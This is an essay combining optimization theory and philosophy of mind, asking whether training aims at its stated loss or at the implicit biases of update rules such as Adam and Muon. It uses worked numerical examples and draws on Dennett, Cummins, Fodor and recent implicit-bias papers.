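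Researchers describe these directions using the *margin*, which is the lowest score on any training example after rescaling the parameters to size 1. If size means Euclidean length, the direction (1, 2) gives the largest margin here, about 2.24. If size means the largest entry, (1, 1) gives the largest margin, which is 3. As in the regression example, the update rule determines which measure of size, or norm, applies.

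Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended this from linear classifiers to smooth homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by some number multiplies its output by a fixed power of that number. They prove that Adam favours a large margin measured by the largest-entry norm, while Muon favours one measured by the largest spectral norm among the network's weight matrices. In both cases, the final direction satisfies the standard conditions for a local optimum but needn't have the largest margin possible.

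They write that this margin objective is "not directly optimized by any of the aforementioned algorithms". The loss in the code is cross-entropy or something like it, and the margin describes where training goes. That margin also depends on settings that seem unrelated to it. Engineers often use Muon for the weight matrices and Adam for everything else, and for this combination the proof gives a hybrid norm that contains the ratio of the two learning rates. Changing only one of the learning rates therefore changes the margin that training favours.

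Gronich and Vardi tested the predictions by training two-layer networks to classify 2,048 handwritten digits as odd or even until the loss fell to 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin and Muon the largest spectral margin. Adam and sign descent with momentum reached the largest margins under the largest-entry norm, and sign descent with momentum did better than Adam. This fits the proof, which shows that Adam comes to resemble sign descent. The pattern also appeared in a common type of network that isn't smooth enough for the proof to cover.

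The proof idealises training as a continuous motion with a shrinking learning rate, assumes that the parameters settle into a fixed direction, and leaves out the tiny constant in Adam's divisor. An earlier proof, for a variant of Adam without momentum, kept the constant and found a bias towards the Euclidean margin instead. As the slopes shrink towards zero, the constant eventually becomes the largest part of the divisor, and Adam then behaves like gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi leave the constant out because it is normally negligible throughout a real run. Both proofs can be right, but the earlier one does not describe a run of ordinary length.

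### When Muon loses its spectral bias

*From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, October 2026) shows the same problem in Muon. Muon is meant to make each update equally strong in every direction. Doing this exactly is slow, so the usual code divides the gradient by its own size plus a small constant (10⁻⁷), then applies a polynomial five times to even out the strengths approximately. The paper proves that with these shortcuts, Muon ends up favouring the same margin as gradient descent on linear classification problems. This margin is measured in the Frobenius norm, the Euclidean length of all the matrix entries taken together.

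This happens because the gradient becomes much smaller than the constant late in training, so dividing it by its size plus the constant is almost the same as dividing it by the constant alone. The polynomial is nearly linear near zero, so it multiplies this small input by a nearly fixed number. The update is then almost a fixed multiple of the gradient, as in gradient descent. Muon's earlier updates shift the parameters by a limited amount, and that shift stops mattering as the parameters keep growing.

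The simplest example in the paper has one training example and a diagonal matrix with entries *w*₁ and *w*₂. The score is 2*w*₁ + *w*₂. The ratio *w*₁/*w*₂ should approach 2 if the implicit bias follows the Frobenius norm and 1 if it follows the spectral norm. In runs of 500,000 updates that included the constant, the ratio moved towards 2, and sooner when the constant was larger.

Removing the constant doesn't restore the spectral bias. Wu and colleagues show that with the standard polynomial and five rounds, the ratio stays between 5/9 and 3/4. That matches neither norm, because the approximation overcorrects and makes the weaker direction the stronger one. They recover the spectral margin by using a simpler polynomial and applying it more times as training goes on. On their experiments' schedule, the code would apply it 63 times per update by update 300,000, instead of the usual five.

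The theorem covers only the limiting behavior of linear classifiers trained on the full dataset. A language model's gradients are unlikely ever to become much smaller than 10⁻⁷, so the theorem probably doesn't show that Muon behaves like gradient descent when training one. Wu and colleagues leave that question open. The result does show that a theorem about a simplified update rule can give the wrong limit for the code people run, even on a very simple problem.

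### Nine update rules on one matrix

The matrix-recovery comparison in Singh's August 2026 preprint shows finer differences among the nine update rules than the two groups in the first section do. The errors below are averages over three runs. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent patterns in the recovered matrix, so it should ideally be about 3 for this rank-3 target.

| Update rule | Recovery error | Effective rank |
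|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.000 | 2.95 |
| Gradient descent | 0.131 | 4.51 |
| Adam with one shared divisor | 0.201 | 5.43 |
| Shampoo | 0.286 | 6.95 |
| Lion | 0.425 | 10.58 |
| Sign descent with momentum | 0.445 | 7.83 |
| RMSProp | 0.527 | 12.80 |
| Adafactor | 0.543 | 10.72 |
| Adam | 0.573 | 14.37 |

Singh predicts the split between the first four rules and the other five from a symmetry. The model stores the matrix as a product of two factors, and rotating both factors together leaves the product, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Under the first four rules, the updates rotate along with the factors, so the choice of axes doesn't matter. The other five rules treat each number separately, so their updates depend on the axes. For instance, if the slopes are (1, 0), Adam's first step matches sign descent's and has a length of 1 (in units of the learning rate). If we rotate the slopes by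 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71), Adam's first step is along (1, 1), with a length of 1.41. Gradient descent takes a step of the same length in both cases.

The same symmetry exists inside a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Singh trained pairs of small transformers that computed exactly the same function at the start, but with one network's parameters rotated relative to the other's. Under Adam, the two networks diverged on the first update, and by the end of training the parts that should have stayed equal differed by 56%. The pairs trained by gradient descent differed only by rounding error.

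But the symmetry explains less of the recovery errors than the clean split suggests. Singh built a version of Adam that respects the symmetry but still gives different rows of the factors different step sizes. It had an error of 0.461, closing only about 30% of the gap between Adam and the version with one shared divisor. Another rule that respects the symmetry had an error of 0.61, worse than Adam's. Sign descent with momentum, which breaks the symmetry, recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate fell slowly enough.

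How fast a rule builds up weak patterns relative to strong ones also matters. When gradient descent starts from small factors, it fits the strongest patterns first and so tends to find simple matrices. Adam takes comparatively large steps on weak patterns, which partly undoes this ordering.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the numbers. Singh is the sole author, the main comparison has only three runs per rule, and its learning rates are the ones that gave the best recovery on those same runs. When Singh instead picked the learning rate that fitted the data in the fewest steps, Muon's error was 0.91 and it fell in the wrong group. On larger problems, up to 256 by 256, Shampoo with a fixed setting did worse than Adam at four of the five sizes.

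The evidence is stronger that the rules end in different places. Singh also filled in missing entries in four satellite and aerial images and compared the resulting matrices at equal training loss. Even with a lower learning rate, Adam's matrix was hundreds to thousands of times farther from gradient descent's than two gradient descent runs with different learning rates were from each other. So this bias isn't a side effect of taking large steps, and the modified loss can't account for it.

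### When no norm fits

Not every implicit bias amounts to finding the smallest solution by some norm. A leading conjecture was that gradient descent on factored matrices finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which adds up how strongly the matrix stretches space in each of its independent directions. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, gave a small counterexample to this conjecture and to the same claim for any other norm.

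The task is to complete a 2-by-2 matrix. The training data give three entries: 1 at the top right, 1 at the bottom left and 0 at the bottom right. The top-left entry, *w*, is missing, so any value fits the data. Every standard norm is smallest at *w* = 0. But if the model stores the matrix as a product of two factors, and smooth descent starts from suitably balanced factors whose product has a positive determinant, the determinant stays positive throughout the run. The determinant is *w* times the bottom-right entry, minus the product of the other two entries.

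A perfect fit would have a determinant of *w* × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1, so the run can approach a perfect fit but never reach one. As the two entries that should be 1 approach 1, *w* times the bottom-right entry must stay above about 1. When the bottom-right entry is 0.01, *w* must be at least about 100, and as that entry approaches 0, *w* goes to infinity. Every norm therefore grows without limit while the loss falls to zero.

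Razin and Cohen suggest that rank is a better description. The matrix gets closer to rank 1 as *w* grows, because one direction of stretching comes to dominate the other. But low rank doesn't fully describe these biases either. In Singh's comparison, sign descent with momentum found a matrix with a lower effective rank than Lion's, but it was further from the right answer. Singh also notes that gradient descent doesn't always find the solution with the smallest nuclear norm.

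Vardi and Shamir (2021) proved a stronger negative result for a single ReLU neuron, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. When training uses squared error, no explicit function of the parameters captures exactly which fit gradient descent selects. We could still predict the endpoint by following the training run, but we couldn't write down a penalty and say that training acts as if it were minimising it.

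## The case that the stated loss is the goal

People who take the stated loss to be the goal think a process is directed at something only if part of the process represents that thing and helps steer the process by representing it. They therefore think it is decisive that the code for training a single ReLU neuron contains the squared error, while nobody can write down a penalty that captures the neuron's implicit bias.

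### Looking inside the system

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". They count learning algorithms as optimizers because such algorithms search through possible parameters and improve them with respect to an objective.

The definition concerns the algorithm a system physically runs, regardless of its effects. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search, so it isn't optimizing for anything. Its designer was the optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call holding water the cap's "purpose" and reserve "goal" for what a system itself optimizes for.

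We could still describe the cap as if it had an objective. A *behavioural objective*, in their terms, is one that an ideal observer would infer from what a system does. Arguably even a brick has one, such as a function that gives 1 to whatever the brick does and 0 to everything else, though this function does nothing to explain the brick's behaviour. They contrast a behavioural objective with the objective that a system actively uses.

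They draw this contrast for trained models, but it also applies to training. In the two-parameter problem, where the model predicts *a* + 2*b* and the answer is 1, gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (0.2, 0.4). An observer who saw only that run might say that the process seeks the smallest perfect fit, or the one nearest its starting point, or the one where *b* is twice *a*. A run from (1, 1) ends at (0.6, 0.2), so only the second description fits both runs. The code contains the squared error but none of these descriptions.

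In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Hubinger gave a practical reason for looking inside models. Two models can behave identically during training, one by pursuing an objective and the other by following rules of thumb, and then behave differently in a new situation. A description of a training process can also fail when conditions change. One proof shows that Muon favours a spectral margin, while another, which includes the shortcuts in the usual code, shows that it favours a Frobenius margin.

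Hubinger also said in the interview that when a search selects things by some criterion, the criterion becomes "an objective of sorts". This need not make the implicit biases objectives, even though they help determine which perfect fit training reaches, because selecting by a criterion means applying it. Gradient descent never compares the sizes of (0.2, 0.4) and (1, 0). It only corrects an error, and the corrections happen to lead to the smaller fit.

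### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

The philosopher Quine (1970) drew a similar distinction in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*. In his example, boys at one Danish school learn English from an old-fashioned grammar based on Latin, while boys at another learn it from a modern grammar. The two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, so the boys all end up speaking alike. In Quine's terms, both grammars *fit* every boy's speech because they describe it correctly, but each *guides* only the boys who learned from it, because guiding requires the grammar to be a cause of their speech.

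Two training programs can make the same updates by following different instructions. One differentiates the cross-entropy, and the other uses a hand-written formula, "probabilities minus target". A norm, however, can describe the result of training without being part of the instructions. When the answer in the two-parameter problem is 5, gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 2), which is the smallest fit by both the Euclidean and the spectral norm. Both descriptions are accurate, but gradient descent doesn't use either norm to compute its updates.

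Quine's standard for guidance is too strict for the argument that the stated loss is the goal. He holds that a rule guides behaviour only if the behaver knows the rule and can state it. A training loop can't do either, so by his standard the loss would only fit the loop's behaviour, as the law of falling bodies fits the motion of a falling body.

A defender of the stated loss therefore needs something between fitting and full guidance. Quine distrusted a similar middle category in the work of the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that native speakers unconsciously follow one grammar even when a different one allows the same sentences. Quine asked what evidence could show which grammar they follow, and insisted that the claim be tied to what speakers are disposed to do in observable circumstances. King's *Quine and Chomsky* reports a consensus that Chomsky answered these arguments, though King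 disagrees. The problem is much easier for training, because we can read the program, edit one line and see what changes.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that a belief or desire can cause something only if a state with the right meaning occurs in the thinker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* reports his slogan for this condition, "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". The condition doesn't require anyone to state a rule. Most people believe there are no elephants on Jupiter without ever having considered it, and the condition doesn't apply to that belief until it plays a part in their reasoning.

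Fodor also did not require that every rule a thinker follows be explicitly represented. People draw valid conclusions without consulting the laws of logic, and a rule needs to be explicit only when consulting it helps cause what happens. Dennett's chess program, which tends to bring its queen out early, represents the positions on the board but never consults a rule about queens.

Training code fits this pattern well. The computer stores the labels and the network's probabilities, and the gradient depends on the difference between them. A preference for small parameters is like the queen rule, because no step computes the size of the parameters. But Fodor's condition is about minds, and a mechanism can meet it without being a mind. The condition gives a reason to exclude the implicit biases as goals without showing that the stated loss is one.

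### Replacing the target

A more direct argument comes from changing only the loss. If we change the answer in the two-parameter problem from 1 to −3, gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (−0.6, −1.2), where the prediction is −3. We can also change the answer during a run. After three updates towards 1, the parameters are (0.175, 0.35) and the prediction is 0.875. If we then change the answer to −1, the next update moves the parameters to (−0.0125, −0.025), and the run continues to (−0.2, −0.4).

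Changing the form of the loss can also change where training ends. Suppose a model has one parameter *w* and three training examples, which *w* = 0, *w* = 1 and *w* = 5 respectively would fit perfectly. Training on all three ends at the mean of these values, 2, if the loss is squared error, and at their median, 1, if it is absolute error. Gradient descent and sign descent both reach these points from any start, provided the steps shrink slowly enough. The result can therefore be predicted from the loss and the data, without knowing which of the two update rules was used.

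In the two-parameter problem, though, replacing the update rule also changes where the run ends. Adam ends at about (0.33, 0.33) instead of (0.2, 0.4). The two kinds of replacement look symmetrical. If we keep the loss and change the rule, the run still ends at a perfect fit. If we keep gradient descent and change the correct answer, the run still ends at the perfect fit nearest its start. Why, then, say that the process aims at a perfect fit rather than at the one nearest its start?

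If the stated loss is constant, its slopes are all zero, and gradient descent that starts at (3, 0) stays there, although the parameters would be smaller at (0, 0). The implicit penalty on steep slopes is also zero, because Barrett and Dherin's formula computes it from those slopes. An explicit penalty on the size of the parameters would still pull them to zero. So these implicit biases affect how training reduces the loss, but don't move the parameters when there is nothing to reduce.

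This reply works, but it doesn't make the loss a more important cause than the update rule, since the parameters would also stop moving without the rule. It also leaves the goal with little content. If the goal is only to reduce the stated loss, a perfect fit that does badly on new data meets it as fully as one that does well.

### What a representation of a goal has to do

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, identify two properties that motivate most formal accounts of goals. A goal controls rational behaviour, and it combines with other goals and with knowledge about the world. For example, someone who wants to run a marathon without getting injured will gradually lengthen their practice runs, and will start stretching if they learn that it prevents injury. Abel and Ho don't offer these properties as necessary and sufficient conditions, but we can still check how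 well a loss fits them.

Losses are easy to combine. Suppose the two-parameter problem has a second example, for which the model predicts *a* − *b* and the correct answer is 1. From (0, 0), gradient descent ends at (0.2, 0.4) on the first example alone and at (0.5, −0.5) on the second alone. The average of these endpoints is (0.35, −0.05), which fits neither example. But training on the sum of the two losses ends at (1, 0), which fits both. Abel and Ho make the same point with a rat and three pieces of cheese. Averaging the best routes to two different pairs doesn't give the best route to all three.

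Implicit biases are harder to combine than stated losses. For example, Gronich and Vardi could not have found their hybrid norm for using Muon and Adam together just by adding two lines of code.

The evidence that the stated loss combines with knowledge, as a goal would, is weaker. Abel and Ho describe a standard experiment in which researchers move the water in a maze. If a rat stops going to the old location after minimal training, the researchers take this as evidence of a goal instead of a habit. In this test the rat still wants water and only the facts have changed. Keeping the answer at 1 and changing how the parameters affect the prediction is therefore a closer match than changing the answer from 1 to −1. If a run has reached (0.2, 0.4) and the model then starts predicting *a* − *b*, gradient descent moves on to (0.8, −0.2), where the prediction is 1 again.

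So the same loss can guide training under new conditions, because the backward pass recalculates how each parameter affects the loss. But this calculation covers only the effects of small changes to the current parameters, and the training loop has no way to use a general fact such as "large steps overshoot on this problem".

Abel and Ho also separate the form of a goal from its meaning. In reinforcement learning, the reward numbers are the form, and the meaning is the ranking of policies that those numbers produce. Applied to losses, this explains why adding 5 to cross-entropy doesn't change the goal. Perplexity, however, can rank networks differently:

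| Correct-class probabilities on two pictures | Average cross-entropy | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Network A: 0.2 and 0.2 | 1.609 | 5 |
| Network B: 0.5 and 0.1 | 1.498 | 6 |

Network B is better by cross-entropy and network A is better by perplexity, although for a single picture the two measures always agree.

This gives defenders of the position a good answer about the program that never evaluates the loss. Slopes at every point determine a function up to an added constant, so "probabilities minus target" represents the same ranking as cross-entropy in a different form. But reading the goal in the code may now take some mathematics, and people also use mathematics to find implicit regularizers, which rank parameter settings too. To exclude an implicit regularizer from the goal, a defender has to insist that some part of the code must represent the ranking, and that producing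 behaviour in line with it isn't enough.

### The update rule is in the code too

The update rule is as visible in the code as the loss, and every parameter change depends on both. Adam's code contains the division that makes the run end at (0.33, 0.33), so it seems arbitrary to call the loss explicit and the result of the division a side effect.

A defender of the view that the stated loss is the goal can use Fodor's distinction between consulting a rule and merely following it. In PyTorch, the backward pass reads a recorded graph of the loss to compute the gradient, whereas in ordinary training the computer runs the update rule without reading a record of it. This difference is real, but it isn't a very secure basis for the view, because the same graph contains the network's own operations, which nobody calls a goal. The loss also isn't in the graph at all when a programmer supplies the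 gradient by hand.

A better reply is that the update rule and its bias are different things. Adam's code represents an instruction to divide each slope by a measure of its recent size, but not the margin that Gronich and Vardi proved Adam is biased towards. Code causes many things that it doesn't represent, including rounding errors and heat in the processor. This reply succeeds, but a defender who uses it can no longer argue that the loss is the goal because it drives the updates, since the causes of the bias drive them too.

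A harder case arises if the programmer writes the norm into the update rule. In the original two-parameter problem, where the slopes at (0, 0) are −1 and −2, sign descent with a step of 0.1 moves to (0.1, 0.1). Another program could list the four possible steps of that size, use the slopes to predict the effect of each, and take the best:

| Change in *a* | Change in *b* | Predicted change in loss |
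|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

As long as no slope is zero, this program makes the same updates as sign descent, but it explicitly limits the largest entry of each step. A critic could therefore ask whether it has a goal that sign descent lacks. A defender can accept that the limit is an explicit constraint on the step and still deny that the final bias is explicit, because the program never measures the largest entry of the parameters. It takes a proof to show that limiting the steps leads to the fit whose largest entry is smallest, and that proof works only for runs that start from zero.

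### When a formula counts as a goal

A mechanism can compute a formula without having the result as its goal. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, the philosopher Egan distinguishes the mathematical function a mechanism computes from the content theorists assign to it when they explain what it does for an organism. Her example is a filter in David Marr's theory of vision that calculates how light intensity changes across an image. The same filter could compute the same function in an auditory system, with no connection to light.

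Cross-entropy is just as adaptable. A programmer can calculate it on validation images just to print the result, and nobody would call that a goal. The natural reply is that training uses the formula differently, since the training code differentiates the loss and subtracts the gradient from the parameters. Egan agrees that "use is crucial" to what an internal structure represents.

That answers the validation example, but the subtraction is part of the update rule. With a plus sign instead, training would increase the same function. So the loss formula represents a goal only together with the part of the update rule that determines the direction. A defender can concede this, because gradient descent, Adam and Muon all have the minus sign, and their different biases come from the parts of the rules that differ.

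Egan's argument also limits what the goal can be about. The clothing tutorial's code would run unchanged on handwritten digits if the pictures were the same size and had ten classes. At most, the code represents giving a high probability to the number stored with each picture, and people supply the connection with clothing. Egan also treats the content that theorists assign as a "gloss" that depends partly on what they want to explain. If the word "goal" works the same way, the code determines which function training differentiates, but calling that function a goal partly reflects our interests. Defenders of the stated loss have to reject this part of Egan's view or give up the claim that the code alone determines what the goal is.

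The requirement of explicit representation is harder to meet in reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues say that the base objective there is generally the expected return, which is the average total reward over everything that might happen. The code usually contains only rewards from particular episodes. We can reasonably say that these rewards represent the expected return through samples, but then "explicitly represented" covers a quantity that no line of the program computes.

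### A step that compares no outcomes

Hubinger and colleagues' definition describes a search for things that score high, but an ordinary gradient step calculates the slope of the loss at the current parameters and uses it to adjust them, without scoring anything.

The best reply is that a gradient step does select among alternatives, even though the code never lists them. The slopes already contain the comparisons. The program with four candidate steps compares their predicted effects one at a time, and sign descent gets the same answer from a formula. In the clothing network, one gradient ranks every possible small change to about 670,000 parameters.

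However, it compares predictions without checking the results. In the two-parameter run that diverges at a learning rate of 0.5, the predicted drop in loss from the first step, based on the slopes at (0, 0), is 2.5, but the loss starts at 0.5 and can't fall below zero.

If having a goal requires comparing actual results, a line search has one but ordinary gradient descent and Adam do not, which excludes most of deep learning. Hubinger and colleagues avoid this exclusion by counting a learning algorithm as a search if it improves the parameters with respect to an objective. They also say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. If moving downhill is enough to count as improvement, a ball rolling into a bowl also meets that part of the definition. The remaining difference is that the training code contains a representation of the loss,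 whereas the ball has no representation of its height.

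## The case that the goal is whatever best describes where training goes

A chess programmer once complained to the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a rival's program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The program represented many things explicitly, but none of them meant anything like "get the queen out early". Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, quotes Dennett's account and asks in what sense the program had this information.

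On Dennett's view, we attribute goals to a system because they help us predict and explain what it does, so the system needn't represent them. If we take gradient descent's goal to be a low loss, we can predict only that a run on the two-parameter problem will end somewhere on the line *a* + 2*b* = 1, but if we take it to be the nearest perfect fit, we can predict the exact point. Similarly, when steps are fairly small, the modified loss, which adds the implicit penalty on steep slopes, tracks the run more closely than the stated loss does. So if the goal is whatever function best describes where training goes, the modified loss is a better candidate than the stated loss.

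### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. We can use physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. We can rely on the thing's design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Or we can take the *intentional stance*, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly.

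The intentional stance works on people, chess computers and, to a small extent, lightning. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking second-best paths. Dennett holds that any system we can predict reliably and in great detail with the stance really has beliefs and desires. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that this holds "whatever its innards".

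According to Dennett, we are free to take the intentional stance or not, but how well it predicts is an objective fact, so goals aren't just a matter of opinion. He imagines Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle on Wall Street. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he phones in an order. But they would miss something real if they didn't see that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market.

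The view handles some cases that are awkward for people who look for the goal in the code. A program that differentiates cross-entropy makes the same updates as one that uses the hand-written formula "probabilities minus target", so they have the same goal. In reinforcement learning, expected reward can be the goal even though no line of code evaluates it. The expression labelled `loss` there need not be the goal, since it is a poor guide to where training goes.

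### Three kinds of inexplicit information

Cummins thinks a system can have information that it doesn't represent, and he describes several ways this could happen in the chess program.

*Control-implicit* information comes from the order in which a program does things. A program for diagnosing faulty circuits might check the capacitors only after confirming that the power supply works. While it checks the capacitors, it therefore has the information that the power supply works, even if it hasn't stored that in memory. The chess program might try its weakest pieces first and move on to stronger ones only if it finds no acceptable move. If it also favours aggressive moves, which are hard to make early in the game, it will soon try the queen.

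*Domain-implicit* information depends on the surroundings. Cummins's example is the directions "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon", which lead to his house without specifying its location. They work only in the right streets, and only while the car is parked there. Similarly, a chess program might use weak tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights.

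Finally, the program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denies that executing an instruction is enough for a program to believe it. A rubber band, for example, stretches when pulled without representing a rule about stretching.

The bias towards small parameters looks domain-implicit. The code only subtracts gradients, and whether this leads to the smallest perfect fit depends on the model and the starting point: it does from (0, 0) but not from (3, 0). Other biases are closer to the control-implicit case. When gradient descent starts from small matrix factors, the strongest patterns grow first, and the updates shrink towards zero as the model fits the data, so weaker patterns may never grow much. The chess program similarly stops at the first acceptable move. None of these biases is itself an instruction, although instructions such as Adam's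 division cause some of them.

Cummins supports only part of the case for counting biases as goals. He thinks that inexplicit information is essential to explaining behaviour, and that we can rightly describe systems in terms of it. But he denies that we can learn what a system knows or believes from such descriptions. In the domain-implicit version of the chess story, he even says that getting the queen out is the opponent's goal.

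Cummins's distinction is also a problem for the view that the stated loss is the goal. He argues that a chess program executes its instructions without representing them, because only the interpreter that runs the program reads them. By that standard, a training loop executes its loss function without representing it. PyTorch's recorded graph is a partial exception, since the backward pass reads it. But Cummins requires beliefs to be available for reasoning and open to revision in light of evidence, and the graph meets neither requirement. A defender of the stated loss can reply that goals have weaker requirements than beliefs, but must then explain why executing a formula is enough for having a goal when reliably producing a result is not.

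Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, suggests that the chess program has a tacit desire instead of a belief. A system tacitly desires an outcome if one of its traits has the function of producing that outcome and no internal state represents it as something to bring about. For example, a fungus that strangles roundworms tacitly wants to kill them. Chandler ties functions to selection, which rules out tacit desires in volcanoes and the wind. But this account fits the chess program badly, because the programmer described a flaw that nobody seems to have intended or selected. The account fits implicit biases only where engineers kept an update rule because of what its bias does.

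### Scoring a run as if it had a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. In its simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to the left or right with equal probability, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. To measure how far the mouse is directed at cheese, we predict its moves assuming that it wants cheese. We don't assume any particular level of competence, so we consider every level of success from worst to best. For each level, we take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, and then we keep the behaviour that best predicts the mouse's moves.

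The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same average for random guessing. Here it is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. Adding a constant to the goal's payoffs doesn't change the score, just as adding 5 to a loss doesn't usually change training. A system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect.

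MacDermott and colleagues didn't apply the measure to training, but we can do so roughly. Suppose a run on the two-parameter problem could end in eight places. Four of them are perfect fits, (0.2, 0.4), (0.6, 0.2), (0, 0.5) and (1, 0), and the other four are not. Gradient descent from (0, 0) always ends at the first. If we assume only that it wants a low loss, the best prediction gives each perfect fit a probability of 1/4, compared with 1/8 for random guessing, so the score is ln 2, or 0.69. If we assume that it wants the smallest perfect fit, we can predict the endpoint with certainty, and the score is ln 8, or 2.08. The last column shows what happens when half the runs start from (1, 1) and end at (0.6, 0.2):

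| Supposed goal | All runs from (0, 0) | Half from (0, 0), half from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Low stated loss | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Smallest perfect fit | 2.08 | 0.86 |
| Perfect fit nearest the start | 2.08 | 2.08 |

(The 0.86 measures size by the sum of squares and treats every misfit as far worse than any perfect fit.)

So the measure favours a description that includes the bias, but how much the bias matters relative to the loss depends on which endpoints we count as possible. If there were 1,000 possible endpoints and still only four perfect fits, the stated loss would score 5.52 and the nearest perfect fit 6.91. The gap would still be 1.39, but the stated loss would account for most of the score. Real networks are probably more like this, because settings that fit the data are a tiny fraction of all possible settings. The bias adds detail to the stated loss rather than replacing it, and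 the modified loss is built the same way.

In a similarly structured experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid to reach a rewarded area while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the area from one square to as many as four, the agent's score for the actual reward fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. They also scored the agent against whichever reward best predicted its behaviour, and that score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest rewarded squares, so a reward covering only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the actual reward did.

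A defender of the stated loss could object that the measure found the wrong goal, since the researchers had calculated the agent's behaviour from the wider reward. But the measure was never meant to recover how a behaviour came about. Anyone who defines the goal as whatever best predicts behaviour must therefore accept that it may differ from the goal used to produce that behaviour.

### Does everything optimize something?

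A bottle cap stays where it is and keeps the water in. If a thing has a goal whenever ascribing that goal to it predicts its behaviour well, the cap seems to have one. Dennett considers the same objection about the lectern in his lecture room. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move.

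Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to match. In *Get Real*, a reply to critics, Dennett (1994) adds that one successful prediction counts for very little. Describing people as having beliefs and desires is justified because it yields huge numbers of predictions, most of them far better than chance.

Whether the numerical measure excludes the cap depends on how we model it. The cap scores zero if it has only one possible behaviour, but 0.69, as much as the perfect mouse, if we model it as choosing between staying on and falling off. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends heavily on the choice of variables. At the extreme, any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. They avoid this by measuring goals over the effects of the system's actions instead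 of the actions themselves, and mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative.

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives a natural justification for penalizing complexity. He considers pictures made of 900 black or white dots, including pictures of black bars with a few stray dots. "Ten black, then ten white, and so on, except for these dots" is shorter than a list of all 900, and Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description like this. Giving each picture a name and sending only the name wouldn't be shorter, because a system with a name for every possible picture would need names as long as the list of dots.

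"The process wants to end at (0.2, 0.4)" is a name in this sense, because it is true of one run and we would need a new goal for every new answer or starting point. "The process wants the nearest perfect fit" predicts where gradient descent will end for any answer and any starting point, as long as the run converges, so it describes a real pattern.

But "the parameters move along the direction (1, 2) until the error is gone" makes the same predictions, is just as short, and doesn't mention a goal. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* argues that talk of a goal is worthwhile when it shows what different behaviours have in common and a description of the mechanism doesn't. For example, an animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different cues, and a physiological account is unlikely to show what unites these behaviours.

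The stated loss does well by this standard. Gradient descent, Adam and coordinate descent move in different directions, but all reach a perfect fit when they converge on the two-parameter problem. Some biases also do well, such as the bias toward the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values. Two procedures that work very differently end at or near that fit. Coordinate descent changes only the parameter with the steepest slope, and ends at (0, 0.5). Gradient descent on the square roots of *a* and *b* changes both parameters at once, but ends near the same point if both start just above zero.

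### How finely is the goal specified?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that it is very hard in general to tell a goal with one set of conditions from the same goal with one more condition. Someone who wants to win a tennis match might also want to win it by a certain margin, or within an hour. A mouse going after a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

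The result of training can also fit more than one description of the goal. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a 2-by-2 matrix, and its only training example asks it to turn (1, 0) into (1, 0). Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from all zeros, ends with a 1 in the top-left corner and 0 everywhere else. No matrix that fits the example perfectly has a smaller Frobenius norm or a smaller spectral norm, so we can't tell from this run which norm belongs in the goal. The stated loss is ambiguous too, since the goal might be a low loss on the batch, the dataset or the wider distribution.

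Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside a system solves this. Different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, and part of the goal may lie outside the system. For instance, a mouse might be aware only of searching for something yellow when it is in fact searching for cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's raw weights, but the classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that goals can't be read off a system's internals, because better classifiers might have succeeded, as Rajcic and Søgaard partly acknowledge. The experiment also tested trained networks rather than the training process, whose code anyone can read. But the code doesn't settle whether the goal concerns the batch or the distribution, so the problem of fineness remains.

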